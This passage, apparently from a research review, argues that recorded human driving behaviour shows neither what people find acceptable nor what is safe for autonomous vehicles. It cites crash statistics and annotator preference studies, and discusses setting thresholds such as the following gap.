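*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* describes slight departures from the rules as socially accepted, but it doesn't test whether people accept them. Drivers may speed because the road is empty, because everyone around them does, or because they don't expect a fine. They brake for speed cameras and then speed up again, which suggests that enforcement explains part of their behaviour. Their own speeding doesn't show whether they would approve of it in a robot or another driver.

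Common behaviour can also be dangerous without seeming so to the people who do it. A driver can follow too closely for years without an accident because the car ahead rarely brakes hard at the wrong moment, but across millions of drivers these rare cases cause many accidents. Kurenkov and colleagues note that road crashes kill about 1.19 million people a year, mostly through human error, and conclude that copying human driving isn't always desirable.

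The preference studies support the same conclusion. In Song and colleagues' study, the annotator preferred the alternative to the human driver's actual behavior in 199 of the 503 pairs that differed only in progress. The failures in Sun and colleagues' data also all come from human driving. However, annotators accepted about 85 percent of the windows in that data despite their low rule-based scores, so departing from a rule is often acceptable too.

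Recordings are still useful for spotting thresholds that may be too strict, such as the sideways clearance required by Hajieghrary and colleagues, but they can't show what a threshold should be. If an engineer lowered the required gap from 3 seconds to 2.25, nearly four in five of the recorded drivers would comply. Whether 2.25 seconds is enough depends on how quickly the car behind can react and brake.
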